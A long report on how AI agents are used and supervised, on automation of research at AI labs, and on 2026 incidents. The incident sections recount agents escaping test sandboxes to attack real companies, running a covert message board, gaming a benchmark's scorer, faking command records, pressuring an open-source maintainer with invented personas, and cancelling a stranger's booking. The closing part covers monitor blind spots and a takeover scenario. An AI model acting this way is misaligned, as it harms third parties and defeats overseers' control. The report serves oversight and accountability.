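Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, found an even larger effect at the AI company Perplexity. They matched sessions that began with nearly the same requests to Perplexity's search product and to its agent, Computer. The search product worked for 33 seconds per session and the agent for 26 minutes. Users' later requests to the agent shifted towards verifying and extending the result. A difference this large must come mostly from the product, although people who choose an agent may differ from people who choose a search box.

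A company that designs an agent makes some of the decisions about its autonomy before anyone uses it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of such products, contrasts ChatGPT Agent, which asks for approval before sensitive operations, with the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, which continues on its own once a user starts it.

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of what people delegate in everyday life, also looks at Comet. It covers July to October 2025 and counts a request only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email program. Personal matters made up 55% of requests, professional work 30% and education 16%. The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9%. The researchers left out business accounts, so the personal share would be lower in a sample of all users.

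The study records which tasks people handed to agents, but not who made the decisions involved. In one example, a user asks the agent to unsubscribe from every promotional email that arrives more than twice a month, so the user sets the rule and the agent only applies it. Searching for and filtering products, which made up 6% of requests, is harder to classify. A user shopping for a lamp decides to buy one and probably picks which one, but the agent decides which lamps the user sees.

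Most people outside programming do not use agents. Johnston and colleagues report that in June 2026, 17.3% of people who used ChatGPT or Codex through an organisation's account had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with fewer than 1% of those with individual accounts.

Even researchers who write code for their work have been slow to adopt agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March. Of these, 81% had tried generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a command-line coding agent more than once a week. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 20% excludes people who use agents less often or only outside the command line. On the other hand, the invitation offered access to a paid Claude account, so the sample probably overrepresents enthusiasts.

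Agent use ranged from 39% of economists to 4% of education researchers. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents, compared with less than half that share of tenured professors. The people who delegate most are thus often those with the least experience judging the result. Nearly all of the agent users had AI write code for data analysis, where an execution decision, such as how to treat missing answers, can change the finding.

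### Stepping in only when something goes wrong

Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and intervening. Its main evidence that these users are still paying attention is that they interrupt more often than less experienced users. The company argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, and it advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action.

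That evidence is weaker than it appears. Users who approve each action can refuse one, so they have less need to interrupt, and some of the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns may replace refusals. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. At about ten actions per turn, interrupting 9% of turns is roughly one interruption per 110 actions. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

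Psychologists studied this way of working long before AI agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described chemical plants and similar processes in which a machine runs the routine and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. The argument for keeping the operator seems obvious, but Bainbridge found several reasons why the arrangement undermines itself:

- People cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people lose effective attention after about half an hour.
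- Skills fade without use. An operator who has only watched for years is inexperienced again, and has to take over at the moment when the process is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual.
- Understanding the current state takes time. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Somebody who has to step in suddenly knows very little about what has led up to the problem.
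- If a firm installed the machine because it decides better than people do, the operator has no good basis for judging which of its decisions to accept.

Managers sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, AI agent users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues mentioned approving commands without examining them. One said that even a long exchange could be mindless if it consisted of replies like "yes" and "this did not work, fix this".

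Only some of this applies to agents that write code. A chemical reaction continues while the operator thinks, whereas a programmer can usually pause an agent, read what it did and undo it. Limited attention therefore matters less when someone reads the finished work than when they watch it happen. Programmers can still lose their skills, though, and still face the problem of judging decisions that are better than their own.

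Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments that followed and distinguished two problems. In complacency, people monitor a machine too little. In automation bias, they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or they follow the machine's advice when it is wrong. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for people's attention. Experts show both, practice alone does not overcome complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The review concerns older technology, but it is a strong reason not to assume that 750 sessions with an agent make somebody a good supervisor.

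Running several agents at once creates this competition for attention. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of the OpenAI employees who used Codex had five or more agents working simultaneously at some point. Among users at other organisations, about two-thirds never ran more than one at a time. The conditions for complacency are therefore most common among the people who delegate the most work to agents.

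### What reviewers notice

After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Each participant saw three kinds of result: correct code, code that visibly failed the automatic checks, and code with a silent defect that passed them. The researchers recorded what participants clicked, where they looked, their heart rate and how confident they felt.

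Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and many were highly confident when they did. Some made only general checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. The sample is small, and people may take more care over their own company's code than over an exercise. But the result matters because supervision by exception works only if the user can recognise an exception, and a silent failure looks the same as success.

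*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they run, because reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch errors and some actions are costly or irreversible. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. People were less involved in harder work, taking some part in at most 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and at most 67% on the most complex.

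In open-source projects for AI research, human reviewers examined a smaller share of changes in 2026 than in early 2024 and wrote fewer comments per line, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). The decline affected changes with and without signs of AI use, so the volume of code may explain it better than trust in AI does. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complain of exhaustion and of reviewing code that nobody can give reasons for.

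Some reviewers adapt when AI has written the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of 239 reviewers, who ranked eight activities by the time they spend on each. Running the code themselves ranked about one place higher when the code was AI-written. The rankings show only relative effort, so reviewers may still have spent less time in total on AI-written code.

He and colleagues looked for damage from careless review at the company that doubled its output. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of submitting an AI-written change than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so the extra fixes mostly reflect busier developers. This is reassuring about faults that people notice within a week or two, but the silent defects in the experiment might take longer to notice.

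No study has yet connected these findings by measuring how many real faults reviewers miss at work as they grow used to an agent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls for field studies and controlled experiments on bias and fatigue, especially among less experienced reviewers.

Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes something similar for agents, which would present evidence in a form the particular user can judge, such as a picture of a web page instead of its code. This would help with faults visible in the picture. Companies are also building automated monitors to watch agents, which raises Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm itself stops working.

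The other remedy is practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or at least train on a simulator. She thought that operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they rarely have to intervene. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees, who had AI generate all their code, already felt that their programming was getting rusty. But in Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 68% felt that they were learning more with AI, and those who delegated most reported learning at the same rate as the rest. People are poor judges of their own learning, however, and Anthropic accepts that their skills could be eroding anyway. Practice without AI may also be hard to arrange. Many programmers refused to join METR's second trial because it required working without it.

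## AI research inside AI companies

The heaviest users of AI agents work for the companies that make them. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, at the prices customers pay, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth used at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI presumably spends less than customers would to run its own models, but few other employers could give their staff so much help.

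AI companies also get to use new models first. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Most of the companies' work is software, which agents can often test within minutes. A hospital or a tax office has none of these advantages, so the companies' figures are a better guide to what agents do under favourable conditions than elsewhere.

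### How AI research could speed itself up

Agents at an AI company speed up the development of better agents, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, whereas agents that improve an online shop's checkout page do not become better programmers as a result.

Whether progress accelerates depends on two things: how much each generation of models speeds up research, and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to develop. Each generation makes research r times as fast as before, but the next one requires q times as much work, because researchers find the easy improvements first. After n such steps, a generation takes

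T = 12 × (q/r)ⁿ months

If r is 1.5 and q is 1.2, successive generations take 12, 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. If r is 1.2 and q is 1.5, they take 12, 15, 19 and 23 months, so AI help reduces the slowdown but doesn't prevent it.

In the accelerating case, the formula gives infinitely many generations within five years, which is impossible because experiments and training runs take time on a limited number of chips. Anthropic expects that under full recursive self-improvement, the supply of computing power and the discovery of more efficient ways to use it would determine the pace.

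Anthropic also argues that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose research problems well. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Agents are good at this work, and if they did it, people could spend most of their time on the few per cent that sets the direction.

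This is a good argument that research will speed up a lot, but a weaker one that the speed-up will compound. If people still do 5% of the work at their old pace, Amdahl's law limits the whole process to 20 times its old speed, however good the agents become. To go beyond that, people would have to make their planning decisions faster or hand some of them to the agents.

### The code that Claude writes

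Anthropic attributes to Claude more than 80% of the code it merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Before the company released Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The Decoder has since reported a share of over 90%.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote only 80% of those lines, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times the typical engineer's entire daily output in 2024. It would be odd for engineers to write that much themselves when some no longer write code by hand. Anthropic's method misses some of Claude's code, and the remainder includes files that other software generates automatically, which partly explains the discrepancy.

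The number of code changes merged at Anthropic has continued to grow, from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September, according to a company engineering post cited in *When agents scale, human-sized systems break first (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026). Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, could not keep up, so Anthropic built a replacement.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. An agent may use 200 lines where a careful programmer would use 50. Agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic might never have assigned anyone to it for that long, in which case the fixes were worth less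 to the company than four years of an engineer's work. In a study of GitHub developers, Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools multiplied lines of code by 17 but raised releases by only 30%.

Employees' own estimates are lower than eightfold, at least for March. In a poll of 130 research staff that month, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Such estimates call for caution because programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also objected to the sample size, wording and framing of a staff survey that the company had used as evidence.

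Anthropic says that many of its staff now consider Claude's code about as good as human code. The company also tested an automated Claude reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused earlier failures of the claude.ai website. People had missed all of these bugs, so an AI reviewer adds something to human review. But without other checks, the other two-thirds would still have reached customers.

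### How Anthropic's automation index works

The share of code is weak evidence about the rest of research, such as planning or interpreting experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader prototype measure, the R&D Automation Index. Anthropic built it from internal work records, including Slack messages. Claude models rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, and the index gives the share of work at each level.

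In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. None of the work was fully autonomous, and more than 90% was at AL3 or higher, so at least 64% was at AL3, where a person still directs the AI closely.

Claude may have improved less than the jump from 1% to 26% in six months suggests. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a slightly better model could have moved many of them up to AL4 at once.

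New work could also raise the share of tasks that Claude leads. Suppose researchers lead 100 tasks, then start 35 more that Claude leads. If the index weights tasks by volume, Claude's share rises to 26% (35 of 135), even though researchers still lead the original 100. Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude for work that would not otherwise have happened.

The ratings may also be unreliable. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. If Claude consistently overrated Claude's contribution, the 26% would be too high, but the share would still have risen steeply. The rise would be in doubt if the rating model or the records had changed between February and August. Outside researchers could check the ratings by rating a random sample of the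 same records without seeing Claude's ratings.

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates the trend to conclude that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data from a prototype index is weak evidence for this forecast. The last step, from AL4 to AL5, also requires Anthropic to stop approving the work.

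### What OpenAI's agents finish by themselves

For its September 2026 report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to examine researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long each task would take a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. The report leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may also be the tasks where mistakes are hardest to notice.

Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents complete more tasks when people help. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

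The results vary widely by type of work. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds two types to those that OpenAI highlights:

| Work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
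| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run mostly has to notice when something looks wrong. Agents fail more often at writing code that serves models, probably because that code has to fit into a large existing system and run fast. But monitoring is not necessarily the safest work to leave to an agent, since a missed fault could waste a week of computing on thousands of chips.

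Because of these differences, the average success rate depends on which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose they give agents 20 monitoring tasks and 80 tasks that involve writing serving code. At the rates in the table, agents succeed at about 36% of them. If the researchers switch to 50 of each, the success rate rises to 52%, although the agents are no better than before. OpenAI warns that such changes may explain part of its reported improvement. They can also hide improvement, since researchers may give better agents harder tasks.

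The amount of work that agents attempt has grown even faster than their success rate. OpenAI counts eight hours of agent running time as one agent workday. Each researcher used 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). That equals almost two agents running around the clock for each researcher. Some of these agents are presumably stuck or wrong, and the time they spend on failed approaches is counted too.

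### Who had the main ideas

For its November report, OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. Those who worked on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, said that people had come up with every main idea behind GPT-6 Astra and that models had helped carry them out.

Pretraining researchers for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about two months later, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, the researchers responsible for later training and for safety monitoring attributed all the ideas they named to people.

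This is rare direct evidence about planning decisions, but it comes from a few people's memories. In a long conversation, it can be hard to tell who thought of something first, and researchers may prefer to remember that they did. Even so, a change between two models so close together would be important if it continued. One researcher told OpenAI that they had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

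OpenAI also found in August that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. But the amount of text is a poor measure of planning, because a recommendation to abandon a project can fit in one sentence, while the code for a single experiment can run to thousands of lines.

People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. According to the September report, the company now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

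### Whether better models are arriving sooner

More code and more agent hours do not necessarily mean faster progress. The best evidence on progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on about 11 weeks of access to the company's data. METR examined staff surveys, records of computing use and scores from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

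METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

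Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI, with wide uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for four-fifths of the increase, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI helped mostly by assisting researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

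In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. By Amdahl's law, making 55% of the research process 12 times faster would double the overall speed, so the polls and METR's estimate could both be right, but the polls could also be wrong.

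A survey at OpenAI points to a smaller effect than those polls. Its researchers were asked how much of their team they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If output is proportional to team size, researchers who consider this an even trade believe that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but it may make people think harder than a request for a multiplier, because they have to say what they would give up.

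OpenAI's models do not show a doubling either. Its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to iXBT. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. The two periods overlap, so the comparison understates any acceleration, and Anthropic uses a different version of the index. Still, the comparison is a reason not to apply METR's finding to the whole industry.

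METR also says its estimate may be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It found no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### Monitoring 30,000 agents

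Anthropic's roughly 30,000 simultaneous agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Spending ten seconds checking each one would take more than 17,000 full-time employees, so the first check has to be automatic.

Mint describes two layers of monitoring. An online monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. An offline system then examines records of agents' past actions for problems that build up slowly or involve several agents. It sends about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

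Business Today reports that the offline system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. If that rate and the weekly count cover the same transcripts, the system processes 50 to 100 million a week, and people see at most one in a million. Whether they see the right ones depends entirely on how well the automatic stages select them.

The number of blocked decisions does not reveal how many harmful ones got through. That depends on the share of harmful decisions that the monitor catches and on how many of its blocks are false alarms. Three hypothetical monitors that would each block 21,300 decisions in a billion illustrate this:

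| Share of harmful decisions caught | Share of blocks that were justified | Harmful decisions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | All | about 1,100 |
| 50% | Half | about 10,650 |
| 10% | All | about 191,700 |

A falling block rate would be just as ambiguous, because agents might be behaving better or might be doing harm in ways the monitor does not recognise. The block rate also gives a trivial mistake the same weight as an attempt to disable a security system.

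Auditors can test what a monitor misses by planting harmful actions and counting how many it catches, although real failures may look different from planted ones. They can also examine a random sample of the decisions that the monitor allowed. With the worst monitor in the table, they would need to examine about 16,000 decisions for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful decision. With the best, they would need to examine nearly 2.7 million. An audit of practical size could therefore expose a bad monitor but could not prove that a monitor is excellent. It would also work only if the auditors could recognise a harmful decision.

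That ability may be weakening. In Anthropic's study of its own staff, some engineers worried about losing technical skills or becoming less able to supervise Claude. One employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Both companies also report their effort on safety. In one sample week of July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research driven by AI, the share was 12%. Soni explains in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that these figures are conservative because Anthropic classifies work as capability work when it helps safety and capability equally. At OpenAI, documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. These figures measure effort, but companies also need more of it as they run more agents.

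### What the companies gain from these numbers

Both companies sell the agents whose success they report, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its assessment on 5 November. High figures for AI-led research may appeal to customers and investors. They also support the companies' public argument that governments should pay attention to how fast AI is improving.

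Anthropic also has reasons to report low figures. Its safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the company has already crossed it. Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than double, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, after seeing the private version and other internal data, judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. So readers cannot correct for the company's interests by assuming that every figure is too high.

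The companies have also called for slower progress, even as they report that their research is speeding up. On the day OpenAI published its September report, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown six days later.

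OpenAI's experience suggests that restricting one model may not slow a company much. After pausing some training in July because of a security incident, OpenAI tightened the rules for its Astra model on 7 August. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

CSET warned in January 2026 that the public evidence on automated AI research came almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. METR's assessment is a partial exception. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free access to their models. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that this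 had happened and which conclusions depended on the removed material.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Helping other developers go faster is a real safety concern, but the public cannot tell how much of the missing evidence was withheld for that reason.

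Anthropic has promised to go further by placing evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. These evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track the published measures. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to report signs of recursive self-improvement.

The value of outside evaluators will depend on whether they can choose what to examine and publish what they find. With the access Anthropic has promised, they could draw a random sample of the decisions its monitor allowed and report how many were harmful. Publishing that number would not help a competitor train a better model, so McCandlish's reasons for redacting METR's report would not apply.

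## Incidents in which autonomous systems went wrong

By July 2026 OpenAI had monitors that read its agents' written reasoning, but it did not run them on a series of internal cybersecurity tests, so the monitors could not stop the agents that broke into another company's servers during those tests. Two AI companies, a government institute and one ordinary user all reported cases that summer in which agents did things nobody had authorised. Most of these cases happened in tests of hacking skill, where testers deliberately turn off safeguards, so they are poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in everyday use, but better evidence of why agents go too far and how long people take to notice.

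### A place in a gym class

An Australian man used OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act as a personal assistant, with one of Anthropic's Claude models. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, he asked the assistant to book his morning gym classes, and it got around the gym's restrictions to reserve classes months in advance.

Andrew then asked whether the agent could also move him up a waiting list. The agent tried cancelling a stranger's place, and the booking system allowed it, so Andrew moved from fourth to third. The agent told him what it had done. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that the agent said it could not put the stranger back when Andrew asked. Neither Anthropic nor the maker of the booking software had commented by the time of that report, so the evidence is mostly Andrew's account.

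Andrew had asked the agent what was possible, and it found out by cancelling a stranger's booking. This looked like an execution decision, but it also meant deciding whether the stranger's booking mattered, which Andrew had never discussed with the agent. The harm was small, but ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, responded with advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks and have a person approve actions that affect others.

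### Claude in tests with an open connection

Anthropic regularly gives its models exercises in which they must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In four cases the prompts described a fictional scenario and said there was no internet access, but the connection was open. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* attributes the first three to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. None of the prompts listed which systems the model was allowed to attack.

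| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
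| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | Decided that it was in a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 systems installed, and used a leaked login to enter a security firm's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation, and continued |

The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic searched about 141,000 past runs only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). That search found three of the four cases. The fourth, from January, came to light in August, when staff were collecting records for METR, which is now investigating all four. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

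Anthropic notified the affected organisations, added live monitors and set new conditions for testing partners. It also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three cases it had studied in depth. The live monitors reliably caught them, but a newer monitor that reviews a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

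### The UK government's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, ran a separate test in which agents had to attack a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and turned off the developers' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

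In the worst incident, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed for the tests themselves. It is now adding some, and evaluators will have to justify internet access instead of getting it by default.

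### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. Agents could install software through an internal service, but they were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with each other.

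AI agents turned an internal service into a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in about 1,300 transcripts. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By 19 July, agents had also gained full administrative control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

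The outside investigation found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI (2026) had first said that the models were trying to steal the test solutions. According to the investigation, the agents had worked out within four hours how to reconstruct the answer to any ExploitGym task. They had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained by cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack gained them nothing.

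Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. It had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July, and staff linked it to the intrusion the next day.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed the internal service. The security team fixed the flaws it knew of and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. The tests then resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the board or what it meant. By 8 July, agents had a new board running.

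### What caused them

| Possible cause | Gym agent | Claude tests | UK test | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty setup | The booking system let one user cancel another's place | An internet connection left open by mistake | Some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution | Unknown flaws in the internal service, and no monitors on the tests |
| Unclear instruction | A question about what was possible | No list of permitted targets | No ban on approaching real people | A minor factor, since some agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds |
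| Reckless pursuit of the task | Likely | Yes, most clearly with Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes |
| A goal that conflicts with the operator's | No sign | None found | None found so far | Yes, though a narrow one |

Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been offline as intended. That is probably right, but internet access explains only how the models could reach real systems. In July the company treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. It revised that view in September, after researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Yet other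 copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence piece by piece and without the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

A clearer instruction would have helped with some models. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 would probably have been harder to restrain, because its behaviour barely changed even when there were stronger signs that its targets were real. In Anthropic's simulation of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

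Agents were most often reckless when a task had no permitted solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The early Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after it could not abort its task. Some agents in the UK test misbehaved even though they had what they needed to succeed, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the behaviour. OpenAI now gives agents credit in training for stopping or for reporting that a task is broken.

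Only OpenAI's case offers good evidence of a conflicting goal. The company wanted to know whether its agents could exploit the programs, while the agents were trying to get a passing score by any means. Some then stopped working on their own tasks and collected logins and access for the group, or volunteered to fail so that others could learn how the scoring worked. Complex cheating and unauthorised messages had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and training had rewarded the cheating. This resembles Christiano's account of how harmful behaviour could arise without anyone designing it, except that the behaviour that scored well was cheating rather than seeking influence.

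The tendency to break into infrastructure during these tests fell by a factor of more than 100 when the agents ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. An operator can therefore greatly limit the effects of a bad disposition without removing it, provided that the protections cover everywhere the agents run.

### What the cases show about deliberate takeover

No published finding describes an agent trying to gain lasting control over people. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. But in more than 7% of the transcripts, agents faked the record of a command, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. These fakes were easy to spot and were trials aimed at the scoring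 program. More careful fakes would mislead a human reading the transcript, whatever the agent's purpose.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In Cotra's takeover scenario, agents first keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. The group recruits newer models and weakens the monitoring while the company hands it more and more work, and eventually governments and armies depend on it too. The scenario describes how gradual delegation could end if the agents are misaligned. Cotra expects agents to be able to take the first step within about six months.

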